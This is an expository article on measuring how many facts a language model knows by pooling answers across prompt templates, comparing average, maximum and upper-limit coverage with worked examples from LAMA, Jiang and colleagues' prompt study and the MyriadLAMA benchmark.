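# Pooling answers across prompt templates to estimate what a language model knows

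## Facts, templates and three ways to count what a model knows

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to assign probabilities to words, either the next word of a passage or a word missing from it. Training leaves it with facts as well as grammar. Most models rank "Japan" as the most likely word after "Tokyo is the capital of", even without access to a database or search engine. This suggests that training stored information about Tokyo in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Since 2019 researchers have tried to estimate how much of this knowledge a model has, usually by asking about thousands of facts and counting the correct answers. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), found 44 datasets that researchers had built or used for this purpose.

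The count of facts a model knows depends on how the questions are worded. A model may answer one wording correctly and another with the same meaning incorrectly, so many researchers now ask about each fact in several wordings and pool the results. Different ways of pooling can give very different totals.

### The fill-in-the-blank test

In this literature, a fact is a knowledge triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tokyo, capital of, Japan). A template expresses the relation in words, with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object, which is the answer sought. An example is "[X] is the capital of [Y]". Filling the slot with a subject produces a prompt, the text the model receives, so one template works for every fact with that relation.

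The most prominent dataset of this kind is LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Its largest part covers 41 relations from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, with at most 1,000 facts per relation and about 34,000 in all. They wrote one template by hand for each relation and kept only facts whose answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word). Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object in a sentence expressing that fact. The larger version of BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words, ranked the correct object first for 32.3% of the facts. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", and 24.3% on relations in which a subject can have several objects and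 an object several subjects.

These scores give no partial credit, and some of the misses were close. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", BERT ranked Rome first and the correct answer, Florence, second, with the same reported probability. Across the whole set, the correct object was among the top ten candidates about 60% of the time. But near misses are weak evidence of knowledge. BERT's next three candidates for Conti were Naples, Milan and Bologna, and it might have listed five Italian cities just because the name is Italian.

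Petroni and colleagues found that their choice of templates affected the results. For some relations, they found alternative wordings that worked better and others that worked worse. They therefore argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know. They compared this to querying a conventional database, where the query must use the database's exact name for a relation. A query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the database calls the relation "works-for", even though the data are there.

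### Why one miss proves little

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) give an example in which BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but completed "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft, the correct answer. It also answered Microsoft when given "___ released the DirectX". A researcher who used only the first prompt would have recorded that BERT didn't know this fact. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training data may have stated the fact in quite different words from a given prompt, making that prompt a poor query for it.

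Scores can vary widely with wording. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), a study on forecasting which facts a model will retain from its training data, gives scores for twenty place-of-birth templates on a model with 13 billion parameters. It reports 21.5% for "[S] was born and raised in", 11.0% for "The birthplace of [S] is" and 2.3% for "[S]'s starting point was". The mean of the twenty is about 10.6%, half the best score. Part of the spread reflects bad questions, since some of the weak templates are odd English and "starting point" need not mean a birthplace. But "The birthplace of [S] is" is a clear question, and it scored only about half as high as the best template.

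A miss can also come from an answer key that is too narrow. In the same study, the expected object for the prompt "Paris is located in" was Europe, and the model scored 4.3% on it because it tended to answer France. France is also correct, so the low score doesn't show that the model didn't know which continent Paris is on.

A wording that works well for one model may not work well for another from the same family, so researchers may not be able to find the good wordings once and discard the rest. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly language and reasoning exercises, under many paraphrases of the instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average, and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

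Larger and newer models are steadier, but rewording a question can still change their answers. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but draw wrong answers. GPT-5 had answered 5,437 questions from one dataset correctly in their original wording, but it got about 10% of them wrong under a single paraphrase and about 25% wrong under at least one of five. The training rewarded paraphrases that caused errors, so ordinary rewording would presumably cause fewer.

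Overall scores tend to hide this. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions that were not designed to trip them up. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 37.4% on average over all wordings. Yet across the paper's models and datasets, up to 23% of questions were graded differently after paraphrasing. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the changes are visible only if every answer is recorded.

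### The table of hits

Take one relation with n facts and m templates, and ask about every fact with every template. Let h(f, t) = 1 if the model answers correctly when template t asks about fact f, and 0 otherwise. Each 1 is a hit. The definition assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The result is a table with a row for each fact and a column for each template, and three rates follow from it:

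average coverage = (1/nm) Σ_f Σ_t h(f, t)

maximum coverage = max_t [ (1/n) Σ_f h(f, t) ]

upper-limit coverage = (1/n) Σ_f [ max_t h(f, t) ]

Average coverage is the share of all cells that are hits. Maximum coverage is the share of hits in the best column. Upper-limit coverage is the share of rows with at least one hit. For a dataset with several relations, each rate is the average of its values for the individual relations, weighted by their number of facts. Maximum coverage may therefore use a different template for each relation.

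This invented example uses five facts about capitals and four templates: A, "[X] is the capital of [Y]"; B, "[X] is the capital city of [Y]"; C, "[X] is the seat of government of [Y]"; and D, "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]".

| Fact | A | B | C | D | Hit from any template? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Lima, Peru | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Accra, Ghana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
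| Vaduz, Liechtenstein | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Funafuti, Tuvalu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Template's score | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Eight of the twenty cells are hits, so average coverage is 40%. Template B does best, with three hits out of five, so maximum coverage is 60%. Four of the five rows contain a hit, so upper-limit coverage is 80%. Depending on the measure, the model could be said to know two, three or four of the five facts.

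The order of the three rates is not an accident of the example. Average coverage is the mean of the column scores, and a mean cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. The two are equal only if every template scores the same. As for the upper limit, any fact that the best template gets right has at least one hit in its row, so it counts there too, and facts that only other templates get right come on top. Hence

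average ≤ maximum ≤ upper limit.

The last two counts are equal only if the best template elicits every fact that any template elicits. In the table, B is the best template overall, but only C elicits Vaduz.

The model gets only one of the five facts, Tokyo, right under every template. Faghih and colleagues report this all-wordings rate alongside the average and the any-wording rate, and call the difference between the any-wording and all-wordings rates the reliability gap, which is 60 points here. They have no counterpart to maximum coverage because their paraphrases are written for individual questions, so there are no columns to compare without a template that covers all the facts of a relation.

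The average is the rate to expect from a wording picked at random from the pool. The maximum matters to a developer who can choose one wording and keep to it, a use that Mizrahi and colleagues single out. Picking the best wording on the same facts used to score it inflates its score somewhat, which Jiang and colleagues avoided by choosing their best prompts on a separate set of facts. Nobody could reach the upper limit just by choosing prompts, because picking the right template for each fact would require already knowing the right answer. This is why the rate is called the "oracle", a name Jiang and colleagues used when they counted a fact as correct if any of forty prompts got it right. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) kept the name in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, where they reported all three rates side by side.

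Template scores alone don't determine the upper limit, which also depends on which facts the hits fall on. If C's second hit had been on Lima instead of Vaduz, every template's score would have stayed the same, as would the average and maximum, but the upper limit would have dropped to 60%.

### How the size of the pool changes the result

Suppose someone adds a fifth template, E, to the table. If E misses every fact, the average falls from 40% (8/20) to 32% (8/25), and the upper limit stays at 80%. If E gets Funafuti right but misses the other four facts, the average still falls, to 36%, while the upper limit rises to 100%.

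Adding a template never removes a hit from a row, so it can only raise the upper limit or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the maximum. The average moves towards the new template's score s, becoming (m × old average + s)/(m + 1), so it falls whenever s is below the old average. The all-templates rate can only fall or stay the same. Adding templates can therefore widen the gap between the most generous and the strictest measures, even though the model has not changed.

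The size of the effect is easy to see by going the other way and drawing smaller pools from the same table. For a fact with c hits among m templates, the chance that k templates drawn at random include at least one of the hits is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. Averaged over the five facts this gives:

| Templates drawn | Expected upper-limit coverage |
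|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 56.7% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 80% |

With one template, the expected upper limit is the average coverage. It rises as templates are added and is still rising at four. So if one study reports 70% from a pool of three templates and another reports 80% from a pool of four, the second model may know no more than the first. A fair comparison would use the same templates for both models, or at least pools of equal size drawn from templates of similar quality.

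Pools in the literature differ by much more than that. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) started from a benchmark with three templates per relation and extended it to five. The place-of-birth scores above come from a set of twenty, Jiang and colleagues used forty, and Zhao and colleagues used a hundred. Lucky guesses alone could make scores from pools of such different sizes differ. If each template had an independent 2% chance of producing the right answer for a fact the model has no information about, five templates would produce at least one hit for about 10% of such facts, forty for 55% and a hundred for 87%. Real templates are not independent, because similar wordings tend to succeed and fail together, so these percentages are too high for a real pool with the same rate of lucky hits, but larger pools would still produce lucky hits on more facts.

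Some evidence suggests that the climb flattens. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers by whether any of up to thirty paraphrases, combined with varied instructions and decoding settings, recovered the correct one. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all thirty (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8). That is reassuring for anyone who cannot run hundreds of prompts. But AI tools wrote the paraphrases, and a plateau could also mean that the tools had run out of substantially different ways to ask. Kim, Gal and colleagues note that a larger pool can move a question from "never right" to "sometimes right" but not back, and they treat their labels as relative to the pool.

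### From a hit to stored knowledge

Treating an upper-limit figure as an estimate of what a model knows requires inferring that a fact is stored in the model if any template elicits it. Researchers currently use this rule. Kim and colleagues call knowledge accessible if at least one variant of the question elicits the correct answer. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested whether small models understand 111 alternative names for household objects, and counted a name as a persistent failure only if the model got it wrong under all five templates. Faghih and colleagues describe their any-wording rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's latent knowledge.

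Results from Kim and colleagues show how much depends on the inference. They tested two models of moderate size, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that at least one variant wording produced the correct answer to 62% of the questions the models had first got wrong. For a typical question in that group, only 13% to 17% of the wordings worked. This could mean that the models have the knowledge but it is hard to reach, or that the correct answers were only guesses.

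The inference can fail because a model can score a hit without knowing the fact. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might do well by associating words that often occur together, without understanding the sentences. Guessing is also easier when one answer is very common. According to Jiang and colleagues, more than half of the objects for the relation "native language" in LAMA are French, and a procedure that always names the most common object for each relation scores 22.0% overall, against 31.1% for the smaller BERT with the original templates. Pooling makes this worse. If one template produces "French" for everyone and another produces "English", the two together score a hit for every native speaker of either language, without using any information about the person.

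A related worry arises whenever the correct answer gets more chances than the wrong ones. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with whichever of its paraphrases the model scored highest, and left the wrong options unchanged. Accuracy on a set of school science questions rose by about 8% to 14%, depending on model size. The study concludes that many apparent errors reflect mismatched phrasing rather than missing knowledge. That may be true, but this comparison alone cannot establish it, because picking the best of several versions of one option would favour that option even if the model knew nothing.

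A model can also know a fact without scoring a hit. The pool may lack the wording that would have worked, as it did for DirectX when the pool was a single prompt, or the scoring may reject a reasonable answer. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of. It answered "marble" and was marked wrong because the answer key listed "Tuckahoe marble". The model gave the full answer when the study restricted it to a fixed list of valid names. Adding templates does not help if the model answers "marble" every time, and the restriction itself helps the model by ruling out the vaguer word.

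The two kinds of failure push the estimate in opposite directions, so upper-limit coverage may lie above or below the number of facts stored. It is a limit only on what its own pool of templates can bring out. The older argument that prompt scores give a lower bound on knowledge has the same weakness, because it holds only if every hit, or nearly every one, comes from information about the particular fact. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge, so they define accessibility by behaviour alone.

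## Forty prompts per relation: the 2020 study of BERT

In a 2020 journal article, Jiang and colleagues started from the LAMA facts and the manual prompts of Petroni and colleagues and tested how much higher BERT could score if only the prompts changed. Their main results are for BERT-base, the smaller version of the model. They reported an upper limit alongside the scores of methods that must give a single answer, and the two did not always rise and fall together.

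### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues had called their scores a lower bound by analogy with databases. Jiang and colleagues argued instead that a model can fail to answer a prompt about a fact it knows if the prompt is worded differently from the training text. For example, if BERT had learned from the sentence "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", it might fail to complete the prompt "Barack Obama was born in ___" correctly.

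The score is a lower bound on what the model knows only if correct answers reflect knowledge. Jiang and colleagues assumed they do, and counted a model as knowing a fact if its top answer matched the answer key. On that assumption, a better prompt raises the score towards the true figure without passing it, which they described as tightening the bound.

But a search for high-scoring prompts can find wordings that bring out more facts or wordings that make BERT guess better. Better guessing also raises the score, which may then no longer be a lower bound on what BERT knows.

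### Where the prompts came from

Some of the prompts came from Wikipedia. For each relation, Jiang and colleagues took pairs of subject and object and collected the sentences that contained both, assuming that such sentences tend to express the relation. The simplest way they made templates from these sentences was to keep the words between the two names, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where "capital" comes before both names. For such cases they parsed the sentence, found the shortest chain of grammatical links between subject and object, and kept everything from the leftmost to the rightmost word on that chain, which gave "capital of x is y".

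The researchers threw out templates longer than ten words and those with only function words and punctuation, then kept the forty most frequent for each relation. This kind of mining is noisy. One template they kept for the relation "religion" was "y tirthankara x". A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the template strongly suggests one religion.

The rest of the prompts came from back-translation, which stays closer to the original wording. A translation model turned a prompt into seven German versions, then each of those into seven English ones. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 49 results by round-trip probability, which is the probability of the German version given the original prompt times the probability of the final English version given the German. They again kept up to forty. For example, "x shares a border with y" might become "x adjoins y".

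The researchers chose the best prompt for each relation by measuring every candidate's accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation, none of which appeared in the test. A prompt can still have an unfair advantage, because the same answers can be common in both sets. For example, a prompt that nudges BERT towards "French" will do well on any large sample of people in which French is the most common native language.

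Choosing a good prompt also requires many facts with known answers. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) reused these prompts on nine models of the GPT family, up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. When they chose a prompt using only five known facts, it scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than the prompt with the best held-out accuracy, and closed 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Maximum coverage is therefore a realistic target for a developer with hundreds of labelled facts per relation, but much less so for one with a handful.

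### Combining prompts into one answer

Jiang and colleagues also used several prompts at once. Their simpler method takes the K prompts with the best training accuracy and averages the logarithms of the probabilities they give to each candidate answer y for a subject x:

score(y) = (1/K) Σ_i log P(y | x, t_i)

The candidate with the highest score is the answer. The more elaborate method replaces the equal shares with learned weights:

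score(y) = Σ_i w_i log P(y | x, t_i)

The weights w_i are positive and add up to 1. Each relation has its own set, trained to maximize the probability of the correct objects in the training facts.

The log probabilities that Jiang and colleagues print for the DirectX example show how the simple average works:

| Prompt | Intel | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | −1.06 | −2.21 |
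| ___ released the DirectX | below −3.19 | −1.77 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | −2.30 | −2.23 |
| Average | below −2.18 | −2.07 |

Averaging the logarithms picks Microsoft, although the first prompt alone gives Intel. Averaging the probabilities would have picked Intel, with at least 14.9% against 12.9% for Microsoft, because the first prompt gives Intel a much higher probability. Averaging logarithms penalises an answer that any one prompt makes very unlikely, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked better in their comparison.

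This calculation can be done without knowing who developed DirectX, but the any-prompt count requires the answer key. The any-prompt count records a hit here because the key lists Microsoft, and it would also have recorded one if the key had listed Intel. A user who wanted to know the developer would have both names and no way to choose between them.

### What the pools scored

The table gives the results for BERT-base, which scored 31.1% with the manual prompts. The scores are what Jiang and colleagues call micro-averaged accuracy, which is the share of facts answered correctly within each relation, averaged over the 41 relations. A small relation therefore counts as much as a large one.

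| Pool of prompts | Best single prompt | Average of top three | Learned weights | Any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 31.4% | 34.2% | 38.9% | 50.7% |
| Mined + manual | 31.6% | 35.9% | 39.6% | 52.6% |
| Mined + paraphrases of the best mined prompt | 32.7% | 34.0% | 36.2% | 48.1% |
| Manual + its paraphrases | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 47.9% |

With mined and manual prompts together, choosing the best one for each relation added only half a point to the manual score. Learned weights added 8.5 points, and counting a fact as known if any prompt retrieved it added 21.5. The weights tended to concentrate on one prompt, with smaller weights on others. For "owned by", "x is owned by y" had a weight of 0.485, while "x was acquired by y" and "x division of y" had 0.151 each. This combination scored 7 points more than the best prompt alone.

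The best mined prompt scored lower than the best paraphrased manual prompt, but the mined prompts had a higher any-prompt score. They also varied more in wording. This fits the earlier point that upper-limit coverage depends on which facts each prompt gets right, because varied prompts tend to get different facts right, even if each prompt is mediocre.

The choice of prompts also affected the measured gap between the two models. BERT-large beat BERT-base by only 1.2 points with the manual prompts (32.3% against 31.1%), but by 5.3 points when each model used its best single-prompt method (39.4% against 34.1%). BERT-large's learned ensemble reached 43.9%, and its any-prompt score was 56.1%. The ensemble weights transferred fairly well between the models. Those learned on BERT-large gave BERT-base 40.1%, slightly more than BERT-base's own weights did.

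Jiang and colleagues interpret the 13-point gap between the learned ensemble and the any-prompt count as room for better ways of combining prompts. Some of the gap could also come from answers that were right by chance, which no method of combining prompts could reliably pick out without the answer key.

### Common answers and distinct answers

The majority baseline, which always names the most common object for each relation, already scores 22.0%. Jiang and colleagues therefore also reported macro-averaged accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each distinct object.

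Suppose six of ten people are native speakers of French and the other four each have a different native language. Answering "French" every time gets six of the ten facts right, for a micro-averaged accuracy of 60%. Accuracy is 100% for French and 0% for each of the other four languages, for a macro-averaged accuracy of 20%.

For BERT-base with mined and manual prompts, the two averages were:

| Method | Micro-averaged | Macro-averaged |
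|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| Manual prompt | 31.1% | 22.8% |
| Best single prompt | 31.6% | 21.3% |
| Learned weights | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Any prompt | 52.6% | 38.0% |

BERT's manual prompts beat the majority baseline by only 9 points on the micro average but by more than 20 on the macro average, so BERT was clearly doing more than naming the most common answer. The improved prompts gain less on the macro average. Learned weights add 3.8 points instead of 8.5, and none of the four pools produced a set of single prompts that beat the manual prompts' 22.8%, including the pool that had raised the micro-averaged score to 34.1%. Many of the prompts the search found seem to do well on common answers, perhaps partly because Jiang and colleagues chose prompts and weights by their success on individual facts, which rewards common answers.

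The majority baseline is also too easy a comparison for the any-prompt count, because it allows one guess per fact while the count allows one per prompt. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the five most common answers to each relation cover 48.0% of the LAMA facts. Five prompts that each gave a different one of those answers to every question would therefore reach an upper-limit coverage of 48.0% while ignoring the subject, not far below the 52.6% from BERT's whole pool.

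BERT wasn't only giving fixed answers. With the manual prompts it got 68.0% of the facts in one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where always giving the most common answer would get less than 2%. The macro-averaged upper limit of 38.0% is also harder to explain by fixed answers, because it counts each distinct object equally. A list of five answers per relation could score at most five times 2.2%, or 11%, and reaching 38.0% would take at least seventeen answers for every relation. Forty prompts could in principle produce that many different fixed answers, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the figure.

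Neither average rules out guesses based on the subject's name, such as an Italian birthplace for someone called Francesco. Jiang and colleagues checked this with a subset of LAMA that leaves out facts a model could easily guess from names. BERT-base scored 21.3% on it with the manual prompts and 29.4% with learned weights, a gain nearly as large as on the full set. This is probably the best evidence that the ensemble's gain came from more than clues in names. However, a model can still score well on the subset by guessing common answers. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) reports that the majority baseline scores 23.8% on it, which is more than BERT-base scored with the manual prompts.

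### One word, more than twenty points

Some of the largest gains came from changing one word. Replacing "in" with "at" in "x plays in y position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points, and replacing "subclass" with "type" in "x is a subclass of y" raised it by 22.7. For a work's country of origin, changing "created" to "made" in "x was created in y" raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and changing "was" to "is" raised it by 10.0. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are brittle and that one word in a prompt may stop them from producing information they have.

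A later analysis by Zhong and colleagues casts doubt on the view that "plays at" retrieves knowledge about hundreds of athletes that "plays in" does not. They split the LAMA facts into two groups, according to whether at least one of several control models could predict the fact after training on other facts about the same relation. One control was a simple classifier that used the words in the subject's name. The others were copies of BERT with some or all of their parameters randomised before this training.

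For playing positions, the manual prompt scored 0.5% and the improved prompt scored 23.7%. Always giving the most common answer, "midfielder", would have scored much higher, at 41.7%. The improved prompt got 56.7% of the 397 guessable facts right, but only about one of the other 555 (0.2%).

The change of preposition probably altered the kind of word BERT tends to supply. In an example from Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large's top three completions of the "plays in" prompt for the footballer Patrick Oboya were "centre", "center" and "midfielder", in that order. BERT may still have had some information about the players, since the improved prompt did not elicit "midfielder" for every midfielder. Testing this would require checking whether BERT gave that answer less often for players in other positions.

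The relation "position held" shows the same pattern. The improved prompt only added "a", changing "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___". Zhong and colleagues found that this raised the share of "bishop" among BERT's answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people were bishops. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 16.1% overall but stayed at 5.1% on the facts that the controls couldn't predict.

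Across all relations, the best single prompts from the paraphrased pool raised accuracy from 41.5% to 47.0% on the guessable facts and from 24.3% to 25.6% on the other, harder facts. BERT may still know some of the guessable facts, so the first gain may not come entirely from guessing. But the 1.3-point gain on the harder facts most clearly supports the claim of a tighter lower bound.

Some mined prompts expressed the wrong relation. Cao and colleagues point out that for the relation "work location", the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.3% with BERT-large, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%. This is one of many cases where the answer depends heavily on the template.

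Odd prompts might explain the high any-prompt figures. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) kept only the prompts from this archive that they judged to be correct paraphrases, and added others that they wrote or found themselves. Their set has 328 templates for 38 relations, an average of 8.6 each. BERT-base got 45.8% of facts right with the original LAMA template, 63.0% with at least one template and 27.0% with all of them. Counting a fact as known if any template worked therefore still added 17 points to the original template's score, even with far fewer and better templates. The scores are higher than those of Jiang and colleagues partly because Elazar and colleagues let BERT choose only among the objects that occur in each relation, which also makes guessing easier.

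Elazar and colleagues also took the facts that no template elicited as evidence that BERT does not store a large part of this knowledge, since it had several good ways to produce each fact. This reverses the lower-bound argument, which uses hits as evidence of knowledge, and it becomes stronger as the pool covers more of the reasonable wordings. Lucky guesses can weaken an inference from hits but not this one, because they can only reduce the number of facts that every template misses.

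### When the upper limit rises and the answers get worse

Jiang and colleagues tried one more way to improve the prompts, which they left out of their main method. They hid one word of a prompt at a time and replaced it with the word BERT considered most probable, given the rest of the prompt with subjects and correct objects from the training facts filled in. They went through each prompt from left to right and repeated the process until nothing changed. (They had also tried a search guided by gradients, but found it unstable.) The starting scores match none of the pools in the table above, so the figures are best compared only with each other:

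| | Best single prompt | Average of top three | Average of top five | Learned weights | Any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 31.9% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 38.1% | 47.9% |
| After refinement | 30.2% | 32.5% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 50.8% |

After refinement, the any-prompt score rose by 2.9 points, while the learned ensemble's score fell by 0.6 and the best single prompt's fell by 1.7. Judged only by the any-prompt score, which is an upper limit, refinement seemed to reveal more of BERT's knowledge. But it made BERT slightly worse at answering questions, unless the top five prompts were averaged.

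Jiang and colleagues thought that refinement could discover better prompts but that some of the new ones had overfitted to the training facts. Both could be true, and the any-prompt count cannot distinguish them because wrong answers never lower it, whereas an ensemble can lose accuracy if it fails to discount a bad prompt. The refinement also used the correct objects of the training facts to choose each new word, so it could have steered prompts towards common answers without eliciting anything the model knew about individual subjects.

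When Jiang and colleagues added templates based on grammatical links to those made from the words between the names, the any-prompt score rose from 45.1% to 50.7%, the learned ensemble from 36.9% to 38.9%, and the best single prompt from 30.7% to 31.4%. The any-prompt score is an upper limit, and its rise is easier to trust because the two methods that commit to an answer also improved.

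## A hundred templates per relation: the 2024 MyriadLAMA benchmark

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published MyriadLAMA, a benchmark with a hundred templates for each relation. They tried to improve on the uneven quality of Jiang and colleagues' many prompts and the small number of Elazar and colleagues' good ones. They used the benchmark to report average, maximum and upper-limit coverage for BERT and for newer models such as Llama 3. The full tables are in *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024), a preprint of the same study.

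### Building 6.5 million prompts

Zhao and colleagues began with the subset of LAMA that leaves out facts a model could easily guess from names. It has 41 relations and 24,643 subject-relation pairs, such as John Lennon and the instruments he played. The first author wrote five templates for each relation, varying the vocabulary, sentence pattern and angle. One template for place of death is "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]", which doesn't mention death. Each relation also has a question-and-answer template.

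GPT-4 then paraphrased each of the five templates 19 times, with instructions to make the paraphrases as diverse as possible while using simple words. Human reviewers removed poor templates. The final set has 4,100 templates, exactly a hundred per relation, so the team presumably replaced the ones it removed.

MyriadLAMA also varies the subjects' names by putting each name that Wikidata lists for a subject into each template. With about two and a half names per subject, this makes 6.49 million prompts, or about 263 for each pair. The upper limit is therefore based on many more than a hundred prompts per pair, which makes lucky hits more likely, especially for subjects with many names.

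The templates are much better than mined ones. The first author rated 200 templates from each of three datasets without seeing which dataset they came from. In the MyriadLAMA sample, 98.5% of templates expressed the right relation for at least some subjects, compared with 40.5% of those from Jiang and colleagues. The rater had written the original MyriadLAMA templates, so may have recognised some. A few MyriadLAMA templates are still strange. For the position someone plays in a team, one handwritten template is "[X] was given the [Y] job", which GPT-4 rephrased as "The [Y] duties have been allocated to [X]". For countries that share a border, one template is "You can go through [X] to reach [Y]".

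Many of the hundred templates are also similar to one another. Zhao and colleagues measured this with a consistency score, part of their BELIEF set of measures. The score is the share of prompt pairs about the same subject and relation that get matching answers, averaged over all subjects and relations. BERT-wwm, a version of BERT-large trained by filling in whole hidden words, gave matching answers 23.9% of the time when two templates came from the same human-written original, and 6.3% of the time when they came from different originals. So much of the variety came from the five templates that a person wrote, even though GPT-4 generated most of the hundred.

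### Coverage with and without examples

BERT can read the words on both sides of a blank. Llama and Phi, the other models in the study, predict only what comes next, so they can't complete a sentence like "___ and Tokyo are twin cities" in the same way. Zhao and colleagues instead gave them the whole sentence with an instruction to predict the missing word in one word. They did this without examples and with three kinds of example:

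- four facts from any relation
- four facts from the same relation, in various templates
- four facts from the same relation, in the same template as the question.

One same-template example for "___ consists of environmental factors" is "___ consists of pharmacy", with the answer "biology". The examples never include the fact being tested.

| Model | Examples | Average | Maximum | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
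| BERT-wwm | none | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama2-7B | none | 33.9% | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama2-7B | same template | 66.2% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama3-8B | same template | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| Phi3-small | none | 42.6% | 68.3% | 86.4% |
| Phi3-small | same template | 66.1% | 71.8% | 83.5% |

The preprint labels and defines the last column inconsistently. In the main table, the column is called "Oracle", and the caption defines it as picking the best template for each fact. An appendix table repeats the same figures under "Upper Limit", but its caption describes picking the best template for each relation. That is the definition of the maximum, which has its own column in both tables, so the appendix caption must be a mistake.

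Same-template examples more than doubled Llama3-8B's average coverage, from 34.3% to 72.7%, though its upper limit fell slightly. They also made the choice of template matter much less. For Llama3-8B, the best templates beat the average by 37 points without examples and by less than 5 points with them.

Which model appears to know most depends on the rate used. Without examples, Phi3-small had the highest average, but Llama3-8B had the highest maximum and upper limit. Zhao and colleagues also compared Llama3-8B with Phi3-mini, which is less than half its size but had a slightly higher average without examples (35.0% against 34.3%). They attributed this to Phi3-mini's textbook-like training data. But Phi3-mini's upper limit was lower (83.8%), and with same-template examples its average was 12 points behind. Phi3-mini had also been trained to follow instructions, unlike this version of Llama3-8B.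 The version of Llama3-8B that had this training averaged 35.8% without examples, slightly above Phi3-mini. So the average without examples is weak evidence that Phi3-mini learned facts better for its size.

### Do different facts prefer different templates?

Zhao and colleagues take the gap between the maximum and the upper limit as a sign that the best template varies from fact to fact and that no single template works for all of them. They argue that combining templates reveals the true upper limits of what a model understands, so researchers should use diverse prompts instead of perfecting one.

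Part of this is true by definition, since the two rates would otherwise be equal. But a preference suggests a lasting link between a fact and a wording, for example because the wording resembles the sentence the model learned the fact from. Lucky guesses would produce the same kind of gap, because they would also scatter hits across templates.

Same-template examples shrank the gap from 15.8 to 9.4 points for Llama2-7B, from 16.6 to 9.0 for Llama3-8B and from 18.1 to 11.7 for Phi3-small, reductions of 36% to 46%. Zhao and colleagues say the gap mostly remains, and more than half of it does. But the examples were about other subjects, so they could show the model only what kind of answer to give, and perhaps which answers are common. A good part of the original gap therefore probably came from templates that didn't make the request clear, rather than from a match between particular facts and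 particular wordings.

When the newer models were given same-template examples, the best template for each relation correctly answered 86% to 90% of the pairs that at least one prompt answered correctly. For BERT-wwm, the figure was 68%. The claim that no template works for all facts is true in both cases, but it describes BERT much better than it does the newer models.

Dividing the average by the upper limit gives the average share of prompts that were hits, among pairs with at least one hit. This was about 21% for BERT-wwm, 39% for Llama3-8B without examples and 84% for Llama3-8B with same-template examples. The last figure means that few of those pairs could have had only a single lucky hit. With an average of 72.7% and an upper limit of 86.3%, Llama3-8B must have answered at least half of the prompts correctly for at least 59% of all pairs. The BERT-wwm figures give no such guarantee,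 because they would also fit a model that answered about one prompt in five correctly for every pair with at least one hit.

If the upper limit measured how much a model has stored, a better way of asking should raise it or leave it alone. The opposite happened with same-template examples:

| Upper limit | No examples | Any relation | Same relation | Same template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 81.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 81.3% |
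| Llama3-8B | 87.6% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 86.3% |
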